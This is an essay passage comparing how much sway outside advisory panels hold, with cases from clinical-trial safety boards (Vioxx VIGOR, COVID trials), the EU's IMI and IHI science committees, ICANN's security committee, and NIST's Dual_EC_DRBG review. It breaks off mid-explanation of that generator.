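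On 13 October 2020 the monitoring board recommended a pause because the difference between the groups at day five had crossed a safety threshold set in advance. On 26 October, after looking at more data, it concluded that the antibody was unlikely to help hospital patients and recommended that no more of them receive it. The trial's government sponsor, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, ended the antibody arm after 314 patients. Lilly said the differences in safety between the groups were not significant.

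This is good evidence that the board changed the course of the trial. The sponsor had not seen the comparison between the groups, and its default was to keep enrolling. But the protocol had already scheduled an early check, so an in-house statistician applying the same rules might also have stopped the arm. The outside board may therefore have contributed less than the gap between 314 patients and 1,000 suggests. The decision was also narrow. Trials of the antibody in patients with milder illness continued, and the FDA authorised it for some of those patients in November.

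The second case was a dispute over how a company presented its results. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a large, mainly US trial. The figure came from an interim analysis of data up to 17 February. The trial's monitoring board, which NIAID had set up to oversee several government-backed vaccine trials, wrote to the company and US officials that the data were outdated. The letter, which reporters obtained, put the figure between 69% and 74% based on newer data.

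NIAID published the board's concern on 23 March. On 25 March, AstraZeneca announced an efficacy of 76% from a fuller analysis, which included 190 cases, up from 141.

The board clearly affected what the public was told that week. It probably had less effect on the final figure, because AstraZeneca said it was already completing the fuller analysis. That figure was also closer to the company's original claim than to the middle of the board's range, and the three-point change was small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The board's letter mostly sped up publication and made it harder for the company to keep promoting the older figure.

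The board did not need its own right to publish because a public agency had received its letter and was willing to speak. A board that reported only to a company, under a charter banning public statements, would have found it much harder to correct a press release.

### VIGOR

Merck's VIGOR trial shows how a board can have the right data and still leave patients poorly protected. The trial tested whether Vioxx harmed the stomach and gut less than naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The radio network NPR investigated the trial's safety board in 2006, and *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a post on the blog Health Care Renewal, quotes much of NPR's report.

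During the trial the board saw a growing excess of adverse events among patients taking Vioxx. At its last meeting, in December 1999, it decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When the chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, the company offered to analyse those reported until a month before the trial ended, and he agreed.

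That cut-off left three of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group out of the published article. The naproxen group had four, so the published ratio was about four to one instead of five to one. Because of the board, Merck did the analysis sooner than it otherwise would have, but the board also accepted terms that made the drug look safer.

Weinblatt and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair. Soon after agreeing to the cut-off, while some patients were still taking the trial drugs, he signed a contract to sit on a Merck advisory board for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. He told NPR that the monitoring board had completed its task by then and that he had always used his independent medical judgement. Another member of the monitoring board, David Bjorkman, first said he had not advised or spoken for Merck while serving on it, then found records of talks he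 had given for the company in 1999.

A Merck employee also attended every meeting, including the closed sessions, and wrote the minutes. A lawyer for Merck said this did not stifle discussion. The FDA's current draft guidance would keep the employee out of the closed sessions.

This does not prove that the ties changed the board's judgement. Several experts told NPR that the board should have stopped the trial, though they were judging with hindsight. The board said it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart problems or naproxen was preventing them. Curt Furberg, a trials expert at Wake Forest University, replied that there was no evidence that naproxen had such a protective effect. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right.

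The board's expertise may have mattered as much as its independence. In a reply to the article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, Merck defended a board of rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician as "a fitting line-up for a gastrointestinal outcomes study". Those specialties suited the question Merck had set out to answer, but the danger turned out to be cardiac, and the list does not include a cardiologist.

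In 2004 the board of another Vioxx trial, on preventing colon polyps, recommended stopping the trial because of heart problems. Merck withdrew the drug from the market on 30 September, as Nissen recounts. Unlike VIGOR, this trial had a placebo group, so its board had clearer evidence than the VIGOR board. Better members alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

### Why sponsors listen

A sponsor that has not seen the results is in a weak position to argue with the committee. This is the biggest difference from FDA advisory committees, because the FDA has studied the same data and often formed its own view. Not every monitoring committee has full access to the data, though. In Eckstein and colleagues' sample, ten charters gave the committee unblinded data, but one commercial charter limited it to blinded data and had no provision for requesting more. Attendees at CTTI's meeting agreed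 that a committee should never have to work that way.

The committee also has a narrow task, which is to decide whether this trial should go on as planned, not whether the drug deserves approval or what it should cost. A sponsor can accept a recommendation to stop without giving up control of its wider programme, and stopping a futile trial saves it money. However, a committee assembled for one question may be badly prepared for a different danger, as VIGOR's seems to have been.

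Agreeing on the rules early helps because neither side yet knows which decision the rules will favour. A sponsor that later ignores a threshold has to explain why it abandoned its own plan. But rules cannot cover every surprise, and much still depends on whether members are willing to press an awkward point.

The FDA gives sponsors another reason to take the advice seriously. It does not require a committee for most trials, but strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious illness. It can ask for the charter before the trial begins and for the committee's records afterwards. It also warns that major changes to a trial can undermine its value as evidence for approval, so a sponsor that mishandles its committee's advice may be unable to use the results to seek approval.

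It is hard to tell how much of data monitoring committees' influence comes from their design and how much from the regulator behind them. According to CTTI, their use doubled after the FDA issued its guidance. No one has compared similar committees with and without a regulator behind them, so their record is poor evidence that a company would defer to the same kind of panel if no one outside the company could ask to see its files.

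Even a regulator may have to ask whether a trial has a monitoring board. Merck had none for another Vioxx trial, protocol 078, which tested whether the drug could delay Alzheimer's disease. The company disclosed this in December 2001, after the FDA questioned the trial's safety data. By then Merck had reported 29 deaths among 1,067 patients taking Vioxx and 17 among 1,075 taking a placebo.

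## The Scientific Committee of the Innovative Medicines Initiative

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) was a research partnership between the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), the drug industry's trade association. Its Scientific Committee advised on what research to fund. Unlike most clinical trial monitoring committees, it had no data that the sponsors had not seen, and regulators could not ask for its records. The companies whose plans it commented on also supplied about half the budget.

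In 2004, the Commission asked EFPIA to identify the main barriers to innovation in European health research, and EFPIA's answer became the basis of IMI's research agenda. The EU formally created the partnership in December 2007. The first phase had a budget of €2 billion. The second, IMI2, had about €3.3 billion and ran calls for research proposals from 2014 to 2020.

According to the European Court of Auditors' (2017) report on IMI's accounts for 2016, the EU would contribute up to €1,638 million to IMI2, with up to €1,425 million to match contributions from EFPIA's companies and up to €213 million to match those of other companies and organisations. The large drug companies received no EU money. They mostly contributed their half in kind, by lending staff and laboratories, while the public half went to universities, research organisations and small firms.

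IMI funded what it called "pre-competitive" research, meaning tools, data and methods that several companies could share. IMI's executive director said nobody could define the category because it changed over time. In practice, it covered whatever rival companies were willing to work on together.

A board of ten people, five for each side, ran the partnership. Each side held half the votes, so decisions needed support from both.

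### How IMI chose a research topic

EFPIA drafted the overall research agenda after talks with the Commission and input from more than 80 organisations. Seven Strategic Governing Groups, covering fields such as cancer, immunology and diabetes, then developed the topics on which IMI would invite bids. The board approved the topics and the yearly work plan. Universities and small firms bid to join the companies behind each topic, and outside experts assessed the bids.

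The Scientific Committee's job was to recommend scientific priorities for the agenda and the yearly plans. It had 11 full members, and its rules called for a balance of experts from universities, industry and regulators. Two members had worked for Novartis, an EFPIA company. In June 2018 EFPIA complained that the 37 people shortlisted for the committee lacked industry experience, and asked to review the list.

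The Governing Groups were also formally advisory. Their members came from the drug companies, the Commission and the Scientific Committee, so the committee was represented in the groups where topics were developed. But company representatives heavily outnumbered the others, by as much as 20 to one in some groups, according to *More private than public*, a 2020 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy.

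IMI2 therefore had two kinds of non-voting advisory body reporting to the same board over the same years, which makes it possible to compare them.

### The 2017 evaluation

A group of independent experts evaluated the first three years of IMI2, from 2014 to 2016, for the Commission. They interviewed people involved in the partnership, including its staff. The Commission published their findings in October 2017, along with the results of a public consultation.

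The evaluators concluded that the Scientific Committee and the States Representatives Group, through which national governments gave advice, had "no significant influence" on IMI2's activities. They found that the Governing Groups had "a very significant impact" on the board's decisions, the selection of topics and the research priorities. They also criticised IMI's agenda-setting as opaque, top-down and driven by industry. Most people they consulted could not tell what the board had done with advisory groups' comments.

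Corporate Europe Observatory selected these passages to support its case, but their wording is hard to interpret more mildly. The evaluators were also working for the Commission, which had no obvious reason to want its own partnership to look captured by industry. Commission officials did complain about the evaluations of both phases, but the complaint that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes was that the reports did not clearly demonstrate IMI's achievements. The plan that followed the evaluation promised better communication between the board and its advisory groups, so IMI's managers seem to have accepted at least part of the criticism.

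A more serious weakness is that the finding appears to rest largely on testimony. A committee member's comment could have changed a topic without anyone telling the member. Comparing the committee's comments with the early drafts and final texts of the topics would be a better test. But the evaluators also interviewed staff and others, so the finding does not rest only on the accounts of disappointed advisers.

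The contrast with the Governing Groups also needs care, because most of their members worked for companies whose trade association held half the seats on the board. When the board accepted a group's topic, the board's industry members were largely approving a proposal from their own side. The groups' success is therefore weak evidence of how well outside advice can persuade a board. It mainly shows that the groups made the important choices before the board met.

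### Why the committee's advice had little effect

One problem was that the committee often commented on topics after the Governing Groups had drafted them and companies had begun to support them. In June 2018, months after the evaluation, it was still asking for "increased and early interaction" with the people writing the topics. But earlier access might not have been enough. One committee member told Corporate Europe Observatory that, in their experience so far, feedback on early presentations had made no difference either.

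The board also had no duty to respond. According to another member, the committee's chair presented its position papers to the board, which never officially replied. The member whose feedback had led to nothing was "a little bit in doubt of what influence we have". These are two anonymous accounts from a committee of 11, but they fit what the evaluators heard. If a board gives no reasons, its advisers cannot tell whether it had a good objection or did not read the paper, and they have no reasoning to respond to the next time.

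IMI's rule for publishing the committee's advice was better than those of many company panels. IMI was supposed to post the advice on its website by default, but the board could block publication without explaining why, so the committee had no real right to publication. By 2020 the website carried three of the committee's papers, the earliest from January 2018, a decade after IMI started. IMI did not publish the minutes of the committee or the board.

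The veto probably wasn't the main obstacle, because the board allowed at least one awkward paper through. In a 2019 paper on the balance between public and commercial interests in IMI, the committee argued that the benefit to public health should be at least as obvious as the benefit to companies, and that IMI should make clear why a project needed public money. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this to mean that the committee still could not see IMI's public benefit after ten years. That goes further than the paper, since a panel can set a standard without concluding that its host has failed to meet it. But a committee happy with the balance would have had little reason to write about it.

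The need for matching funds was probably the biggest obstacle. One committee member said that if no drug company would put up the matching contribution, a project the committee thought useful to society would not happen.

Suppose the committee had proposed a €20 million project on a neglected disease. The EU could have paid €10 million, but companies would have had to pledge staff and facilities worth the other €10 million. The committee might have persuaded all ten board members and still failed, because the pledges came from individual companies' research budgets. It most needed to convince the companies' heads of research, whom it did not advise.

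The board itself depended on industry pledges, and in 2019 a gap in them threatened to delay a call for proposals. According to the minutes, EFPIA would urge the companies' research heads to say how much they could realistically commit. The board went ahead with the call without knowing what the companies would contribute.

Even the Commission, which held half the votes and provided half the money, could not get a topic funded on its own. In March 2018 the board discussed biopreparedness, which covers planning for threats such as epidemics. According to the minutes, EFPIA's companies did not support the scope of a regulatory topic the Commission had proposed, although they wanted to keep discussing the wider theme. The Commission could also block industry proposals. In April 2019 a proposal from the drug company GSK failed to win support, partly because it might overlap with another EU research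 programme.

A panel in this position has a better chance of stopping a topic than of adding one. It can stop a topic by convincing one side of the board, but adding one requires the agreement of both sides and a company willing to pay. This is a disadvantage if the panel's main concern is neglected research, as some of the Scientific Committee's members suggested.

The committee had an alternative to relying on drug companies, because charities and other organisations could join IMI2 as associated partners and the EU could match their contributions too. The TB Alliance, a non-profit developer of tuberculosis drugs, joined in 2018. But the EU had set aside only €213 million, about 13% of its total, to match contributions from outside EFPIA, and the committee would still have had to find a partner with money.

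The companies' contribution was also hard to check. The evaluators reported that companies often refused to show auditors the timesheets behind their in-kind contributions, saying that the records could reveal confidential work. Time that company staff spent in the Governing Groups also counted towards the total, so a company could be credited for hours spent helping to write the research topics, as part of the same contribution that gave it a say over them.

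### The industry's defence and IMI's results

According to the evaluators, the industry side, represented by EFPIA, considered its large role in choosing topics justified because companies were paying for half of the projects. This is a reasonable argument for giving companies a strong voice. Companies also know where drug development gets stuck, and they may not use a tool that none of them wants to help build. But taxpayers were paying for the other half, so the same argument gives them an equal claim to shape the topics.

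In its defence, the Commission said that it held half the votes on the board and that nothing could pass without its agreement. It also said that IMI's advisory bodies, including the Scientific Committee, safeguarded the public interest. The evaluators had already found that the committee had no significant influence, so citing it as a safeguard looks like legitimation. But the Commission may have believed that later improvements had made the committee more effective, and one member said that it had become more active since the evaluation.

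The Commission also said that IMI's agenda fully matched the World Health Organization's 2013 list of priorities for new medicines. Corporate Europe Observatory searched IMI's project descriptions for the 25 areas on the list and found no projects for several of them, including hearing loss, conditions of newborn babies and severe bleeding after childbirth. This casts doubt on the claim of a full match, although a keyword search can miss relevant work and cannot show whether the Scientific Committee had recommended any of these areas.

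EFPIA itself had once given support to the committee's question about why projects needed public money. It wrote that IMI offered large savings in some cases because its projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". GSK, however, said that one project would "definitely not" have been possible without IMI. Both statements could be true of different projects, and an adviser with access to company plans might have been able to tell which projects companies would have done without IMI.

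IMI produced useful research. Its projects contributed to an approved Ebola vaccine, and Johnson & Johnson sped up work on a stalled Ebola vaccine after IMI made the disease a priority. Science|Business' *It is hard to define return on EU’s €3.3B Innovative Medicines Initiative* (2017) reported that the evaluators considered the programme relevant and justified but found only limited examples of it delivering on its goals.

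The final evaluation was more positive. The consultancy Prognos wrote it for the European Commission, together with an early review of IMI's successor, and both appeared in *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024). Prognos found that IMI2 had done well on most of its performance indicators and beaten many of its targets, producing a large number of research tools and processes. Small firms took part less than planned. IMI2 began reporting on its own set of indicators only in 2018, four years after it started.

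A partnership can fund worthwhile projects while ignoring its advisers, particularly when its members know the field. IMI's good results therefore don't prove that its committee had any power, and we can't tell from them whether IMI would have done better, or spent more on neglected diseases, if it had listened to the committee.

### The Science and Innovation Panel

The Innovative Health Initiative (IHI) replaced IMI2 in November 2021 and is due to run until the end of 2027. EFPIA now represents industry alongside associations for medical technology and biotechnology companies. IHI replaced the Scientific Committee with a Science and Innovation Panel, which advises the board. Anyone can submit a project idea through IHI's website, and the panel reviews the submissions, according to *IHI In Focus 2022*.

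The panel is less external than the old committee because its members include representatives of national governments and of the two sides of the board it advises, the Commission and the industry. This may make its advice easier to act on, because both sides have already had a chance to object, but it may also discourage the panel from recommending anything that either side dislikes.

IHI has clearly improved at publishing its panel's reports. By autumn 2025 the panel had produced 12 reports to the board. IHI's *12th Report to the IHI JU Governing Board* (2025) is surprisingly frank for a public–private partnership. At its September 2025 meeting, the panel discussed eight preliminary ideas for 2026, three from the industry associations and five from the Commission.

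The panel criticised ideas from both industry and the Commission. It thought an industry proposal for a European network to support start-ups seemed heavily driven by industry, and doubted that IHI was the right body to run it, though it could accept a pilot. It questioned whether another industry idea, on using AI to recruit patients for clinical trials, would add much to existing tools. It judged that the Commission's plan to expand genetic research in Africa did not fit IHI well as presented, and that its idea on the cybersecurity of medical devices lacked detail about outcomes.

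The panel was more favorable to an idea for trials of existing drugs in new uses. It said public funding is essential because such trials often have little commercial value. Matching funds make this kind of topic difficult, although the proposal relied on support from industry.

The panel also reviewed the five latest ideas from the public. It already supported one, which IHI was assessing for a possible call in late 2026. It considered two unsuitable, kept one on condition that its scope changed, and discussed the fifth in more detail.

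It now sees ideas while they are still preliminary, which addresses part of the old committee's complaint. But it said in the report that it received the papers for all eight ideas only the day before the meeting, leaving little time to read about subjects as different as organ transplants and alternatives to animal testing.

The reports record the panel's views but not what the board did in response. Prognos did not settle the question either. Its review of IHI covered the period up to June 2023, when the first projects had only just started. For the two evaluations, Prognos interviewed 20 people: four from the programme's management, six from partner organisations, two from the States' Representatives Group and eight who had received funding. It did not list members of the Scientific Committee or the new panel as an interview group. The interviewees said the governance arrangements worked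 well, but most of them ran the partnership or benefited from it.

In its summary, Prognos did not say whether the panel had changed any topics. It recommended that IHI routinely monitor how its governing and advisory bodies work together, especially in proposing and developing topics. If IHI did so, it could publish the results as a recommendation register.

Outsiders can already do part of this work by comparing the panel's published opinions on the eight ideas with the texts of IHI's later calls, to see whether the criticised ideas disappeared, changed or went ahead unchanged. A change would still not prove influence, because the panel's own members from industry and the Commission might have planned it already. Ideas that never became calls would be just as hard to interpret, because IHI still requires industry to match the EU's contribution. A good idea may fail because the board rejected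 the panel's advice or because no company wanted to pay.

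## ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. It decides which new endings can join .com and .org, and it signs contracts with the companies that run them. Since 2002 its Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) has advised it on threats to the naming system. IMI's Scientific Committee wanted research that drug companies would have to help pay for, whereas SSAC more often asks ICANN to forbid or delay something, which ICANN can do through its contracts.

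ICANN's bylaws require an outside review of the committee at least every five years. *Independent Review of the ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee* (Hershkop, Llop and colleagues, 2018) describes a committee of 37 unpaid technical experts from industry and research. The members elect their leaders and choose new members, subject to the board's approval. Terms last three years, with no limit on renewals. Three ICANN employees help with research and drafting.

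Unlike the FDA's committees, SSAC picks most of its own topics. The board can ask for advice, but a project goes ahead only if a member wants to lead it and enough others have time to help. SSAC works by consensus, and a member who disagrees with a report can say so in a section at the end.

The board cannot stop the committee from publishing. A liaison, who sits with the board but has no vote, sends directors each report 48 hours before the committee posts it online. Directors told the reviewers that they relied heavily on the liaison, who often wrote them a plain summary. The committee cannot make anyone follow its advice because it has "no official authority to regulate, enforce or adjudicate" (SSAC 2012).

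### The dotless-domain decision

A dotless domain is a domain ending used as a complete address, so typing "search" alone would open a website. In early 2012 ICANN was taking applications for hundreds of new endings, and companies that wanted their brand as an ending asked whether they could use it this way.

People already use single words as addresses on private networks. An office worker types "printer1" to reach a machine down the corridor, and the computer completes the name from a list that the network's administrator controls. "printer1" might become printer1.example.com in one office and printer1.example.net in another. If a public website had the same one-word name, the word could lead to different places depending on the user's location, and private traffic could go to a stranger.

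In its report of 23 February 2012, the committee examined how existing software would handle domain names with no dot. Some browsers would add ".com" to the name or send it to a search engine. Mail servers that followed the standard would reject an address with no dot after the @ sign. Windows could treat a dotless site as part of the company's own network and give it privileges that, on some settings, included running code. With no member objecting, the committee advised ICANN to ban by contract, wherever it could, the technical records that make a dotless name work, and to discourage them everywhere else.

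The board responded on 23 June 2012 by thanking the committee and telling staff to consult the public and send the board a briefing by 1 September. ICANN's *SSAC Report on Dotless Domains* (2012), a page that tracks the resolution, notes that the rules for applicants already allowed only a few kinds of DNS record at the top of a new domain ending. Those rules would "probably" bar dotless names, but an applicant could ask for an exception.

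Staff missed the September deadline and were still promising the briefing on 27 November, when Sheng and Arias (2012) summarised the responses in *Report of Public Comments*. Microsoft and Mozilla supported a ban, and Mozilla said it might make its software ignore dotless records if they caused trouble. Donuts, which had applied for many new endings, said that about 16 country endings already had such records without apparent harm. AFNIC, which runs France's .fr, thought any problems would affect only that ending's users. Uniregistry, another applicant, suggested that some supporters of a ban had commercial motives. It also argued that the bylaws did not let ICANN impose contract terms solely because an advisory committee had recommended them.

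On 6 April 2013, Google's subsidiary Charleston Road Registry (2013) told ICANN that it wanted to run .search as a dotless service that would send users to their preferred search engine. ICANN gave preliminary approval to this change in Google's application. *Microsoft & Yahoo Tells ICANN Not To Allow Google's Dotless .Search App* (Berkens, 2013) reports that Microsoft and Yahoo, which had their own search businesses, objected in June.

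ICANN had by then hired a security firm, Carve Systems, to study the risks. On 10 July, before the firm finished, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a group of senior engineers that oversees internet standards, published *Dotless Domains Considered Harmful* (2013). The IAB called SSAC's report a reasonable summary of the technical problems and added that standards going back to 1989 already recommended against sending one-word names to the internet's central directory.

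Carve's *Dotless Domain Name Security and Stability Study* (Zusman, Allen and Umadas, 2013), delivered on 29 July, listed 25 risks, selected ten and confirmed eight. The study did not call for a ban. It recommended that, if ICANN allowed dotless names, ICANN should exclude dangerous words, warn software makers and commission two further studies.

On 13 August 2013, a committee of directors that held the board's full powers affirmed that "the use of dotless domains is prohibited". ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2013) cites the risks that SSAC, the IAB and Carve had identified and "the impracticality of mitigating" them.

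### How much of the ban was the committee's doing

SSAC's report started the process that led to the ban on dotless names. The public consultation was about the report's recommendations, and ICANN commissioned the Carve study to help plan how to carry them out. Carve offered a way to allow some dotless names, but ICANN's directors chose the prohibition that SSAC had recommended nearly 18 months earlier.

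But the ban changed less than it seems to have. Demand Media, another domain company, had told the consultation that ICANN was spending time banning something it already prohibited. Murphy (2013) wrote in *Dotless domains are dead* that the decision mattered because it removed the chance of an exception. Bret Fausett of Uniregistry disputed even that in a comment under the article, saying he expected a company to put a dotless proposal through ICANN's normal review of new services one day.

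If Murphy is right, the decision replaced a case-by-case review with a flat refusal. Google would otherwise have had to convince technical evaluators that its service was safe, and it might well have failed. The IAB, Microsoft and Mozilla also opposed dotless names, and Mozilla could have made them useless in its own browser without ICANN's help. Murphy thought Microsoft was partly motivated by competition in search. If so, it would probably have fought Google's plan whatever SSAC had written, though that doesn't make its security argument wrong.

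SSAC probably turned a weak default into a firm rule and gave the other opponents a public document to cite. It was also unusually close to the people it advised. Its report lists Steve Crocker, then chair of ICANN's board, as a contributor. His involvement may have helped get the advice considered, and it makes the panel's influence harder to separate from the board's own views.

### Name collisions

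Dotless names are one form of a wider problem called name collision. In the first of two studies for ICANN, Scarfone Cybersecurity (2020) defines a name collision as people using the same domain name in contradictory ways at the same time. Many companies used made-up endings such as .corp on their private networks, which was harmless as long as no public .corp existed. If ICANN created one, a laptop trying to reach its office server from a hotel could contact a stranger's machine instead.

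On 15 November 2010, SSAC published a paper warning about queries for non-existent domain endings that reach the internet's central directory. This was more than a year before ICANN opened applications for new endings, early enough to affect the rules. ICANN barred applications for .local, which Apple devices use to find each other, but accepted them for .corp, .home and .mail. Mozilla counted seven companies that wanted .mail and noted that thousands of firms must have an internal server with that name.

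ICANN took broader action only after it had received the applications. In August 2013 it said that 20% of the proposed endings needed further study (ICANN, 2013). SSAC published more specific advice on reducing collision risk that November, and in 2014 ICANN introduced "controlled interruption". For a trial period, a new ending returns a deliberately useless address to anyone who looks it up. A company system that has been leaking queries then stops working, which leads its administrators to look for the cause.

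Controlled interruption has been ICANN's only method of warning people about name collisions since 2014, according to its second collision study (ICANN, 2024). It worked as an alert, but the disruption it caused ranged from mild to severe. ICANN never put .corp, .home or .mail into use, and its board ended the applications for them in 2018.

It is difficult to say how much of this the committee caused. Its 2010 warning evidently did not persuade ICANN to rule out the three riskiest domain endings before companies applied for them, and by 2013 software makers and ICANN's own consultants were raising the same danger. SSAC was right early, but a correct early warning, even from a regulator, can fail to change anyone's mind until applicants are waiting for a decision.

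The committee's influence on the rules for the 2026 application round, the first since 2012, is easier to see. ICANN's board had asked it for guidance on .corp, .home and .mail and on name collisions in general. This led to the Name Collision Analysis Project, the largest SSAC had taken on, which a 2018 proposal estimated could cost more than $3 million over three years. ICANN drew on the project's second study, published in April 2024, when drafting the new rules. The draft provided for a Technical Review Team to assess proposed domain endings and listed four assessment methods from the study. Previously, the only method had been controlled interruption.

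SSAC still found gaps in the draft. In *SSAC report and apology for the ALAC Monthly meeting on 26/08*, Matthias Hudobnik summarised its July 2025 comments for the committee that represents ordinary internet users at ICANN. The draft seemed to identify high-risk domain endings only after ICANN had temporarily switched them on, and SSAC wanted the review team to be able to stop one beforehand if existing data showed the danger. It also wanted the team to look beyond domain-name traffic. For example, the .wallet ending used in blockchain naming systems might collide with a public .wallet.

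### Internal-name certificates

SSAC got a faster response to one part of the collision problem from organisations it does not formally advise. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm a website's identity, and the companies that issue them normally check that the buyer controls the name. Issuers often skipped this check for names that seemed to exist only on private networks, because nobody could control a name like "mail" on the public internet. Once ICANN started selling new domain endings, someone holding such a certificate could impersonate a real site.

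In its report on dotless domains, SSAC had written that most issuers did this "until very recently". Ian Fette, a Google employee whom the committee had consulted, corrected the committee in the public comments that October. He wrote that the rules still allowed unchecked certificates and that nobody knew how many already overlapped with proposed domain endings such as .delta.

The committee published an advisory on the problem in early 2013. Before it came out, ICANN staff alerted the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules. The Forum had already planned to phase out these certificates over several years, and it then moved up the deadline for names that matched new domain endings. Zusman and colleagues cite the Forum's new rules as an attempt to reduce the risk, although they still obtained new dotless certificates during their study that summer.

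This is one of the clearer examples of the committee's influence, because the Forum changed its timetable soon after hearing the warning. ICANN had no power over certificate issuers, but browser makers did, because they could make an issuer's certificates unsellable by rejecting them. Some of the credit belongs to Fette, whose public comment made the same point months earlier.

### What the register shows

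ICANN tracks recommendations in its public Action Request Register, which grew out of an October 2016 review of the committee's past advice. Each item passes through five phases: ICANN acknowledges the advice, checks that it has understood it, evaluates it, implements it if the board accepts it, and closes the item.

ICANN's *Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) Advice* lists issue and closing dates for the committee's documents, which allows some simple counts. Few advisory panels have a similar record. The table covers 53 documents that ICANN had closed by July 2026, grouped according to their titles. Of these, 40 were issued between November 2010 and October 2016.

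| Type of document | Number | Median time to closure | Closed within a year | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and responses | 23 | 7 months | 15 | 12 years |
| Advisories | 14 | 5.4 years | 2 | 11 years |
| Reports and others | 16 | 16 months | 6 | 14 years |

The table leaves out the advisory on internal-name certificates because the date in the register is almost certainly wrong. The register dates it to January 2016 but lists it between documents from October 2012 and March 2013, which is where it belongs.

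ICANN closes SSAC's comments quickly because most of them are contributions to consultations run by others. SSAC sent its comments on the 2026 collision rules on 22 July 2025, and ICANN closed the entry the next day. The closure meant that the board had nothing to decide, but it does not show whether the drafters took the advice.

Advisories take longer to close because they tend to ask ICANN to act. The waiting times also partly reflect how often staff updated the list. They closed 19 documents on four dates, including five on 17 December 2024. One of those five, a report on the growth of the internet's central directory, had been open for 14 years. The waiting times exclude documents still open in July 2026, which makes the waits look shorter than they are.

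ICANN can close SSAC advice without adopting it. In the register for the end of 2021, ICANN (2021) marked seven of the eight parts of one SSAC paper, on registration data, as needing no board action. Those parts were comments on another group's draft, which that group was free to ignore. The eighth part asked ICANN to concentrate on building a system that would give people with a legitimate reason access to the data. That part was still under review, and the paper did not close until May 2026, almost five years after SSAC issued it.

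ICANN can close a piece of SSAC advice before the problem is settled. It closed the 2010 collision warning on 24 May 2021, ten and a half years after SSAC published it, when the second collision study was still almost three years away and the new application rules were further off. The dotless report is a rare case in which the closing date matches the date of the decision. The register's entry for it, ICANN's *SSAC Report on Dotless Domains*, refers to the ban of 13 August 2013, and the list gives the same day as the closing date.

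An item can also stay open long after ICANN has acted. Controlled interruption began in 2014, but the committee's November 2013 advisory on reducing collision risk stayed open until May 2021.

A reader needs the board's resolution to find out whether ICANN adopted a piece of advice. In August 2024, SSAC made three recommendations about automating the records that link a domain to its digital signatures. The board accepted all three in September 2025, according to ICANN's *Board Technical Committee (BTC) Activity Report*. The first needed no action. For the second, the board told staff to create a fast-track approval route for companies that wanted to automate. It accepted the third, on practical guidance, on the understanding that ICANN would try to get the guidance written through the body that develops internet standards. The agreement rate would be three out of three, but only the second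 recommendation clearly changed ICANN's own procedures.

The 2018 reviewers also found that acceptance was not the main bottleneck. Of the committee's 46 open items on 31 July that year, the board had already accepted 27 and was waiting for staff to carry them out, and another 12 were at the closing stage. The register showed only general notes on progress, with no date for the last update and nobody named as responsible. Hershkop and colleagues recommended adding both.

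### The 2018 review

Hershkop and colleagues interviewed 42 people and ran an online survey, which 52 people completed and up to 80 answered in part. Nearly everyone thought the committee was important to ICANN. Of the 74 respondents who rated how well it did its job, 58% called it effective or very effective, 20% were neutral and 12% called it ineffective or very ineffective. Members of the committee and the board were more positive than people elsewhere in ICANN.

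These are opinions from a small group, many of whom had a stake in the result. A working party from the committee helped refine the survey and suggested people to interview. Two of ICANN's industry groups complained that the review had heard too little from outsiders. The reviewers said they had sought a range of views and did not base their conclusions mainly on how many people held each view, which is sensible with so few respondents.

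Only 19 people, all from the board or the committee, answered the question about whether the board follows SSAC's advice. Most said the board implemented it often or more than often, and one said not often. This is encouraging, but like any agreement rate, it does not measure influence.

The main complaint was that the committee's advice came too late. In the survey, 17 people put faster advice among the top three improvements the committee needed, and no other answer got more than 12. Directors wanted advice in time for their decisions. Committee members complained instead that the board was slow to act. An internal analysis found that some advice waited more than two years for a board resolution and then more than a year for staff to implement it.

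The dotless case shows why timing matters. The committee's report is dated six weeks after the version of the applicants' rulebook that it cites, so companies were already applying under the published rules. Uniregistry argued against the ban on the grounds that ICANN should not give applicants materially different contract terms from those it had published when they applied. Early advice is easier to follow, but timing alone does not give the board a reason to follow it. ICANN accepted the applications for .corp, .home and .mail even though the 2010 collision warning came early.

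The reviewers suggested that SSAC sometimes give the board a "quick look" at an issue, setting out members' differing opinions without waiting for agreement. They wanted consensus to remain the normal method, because the committee's credibility depends on careful technical work. Speeding up that work would be hard because the members are volunteers. Of the 15 who answered a question about their workload, eight said they were already giving more time than they would like.

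## The outside review of NIST's cryptography standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that sets encryption standards. Federal agencies must follow them outside national security work, and companies and governments around the world have adopted many of them. In 2014 NIST asked outside experts how one of its standards had come to contain a probable back door. Unlike ICANN's security committee, which works all year and mostly picks its own topics, these experts were brought in after the damage was done, for a review that took about three months.

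### A generator with unexplained constants

Computers need random numbers to make the secret keys that protect messages. Physical sources of randomness are too slow to supply them all, so software stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating such a stream. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts those of others.

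Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but it can't feasibly work backwards from the result to that number. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply P by the state and take a number, r, from the result.
2. Multiply Q by r, drop 16 bits of the resulting number and release the rest as output.
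3. Multiply P by r to get the next state.

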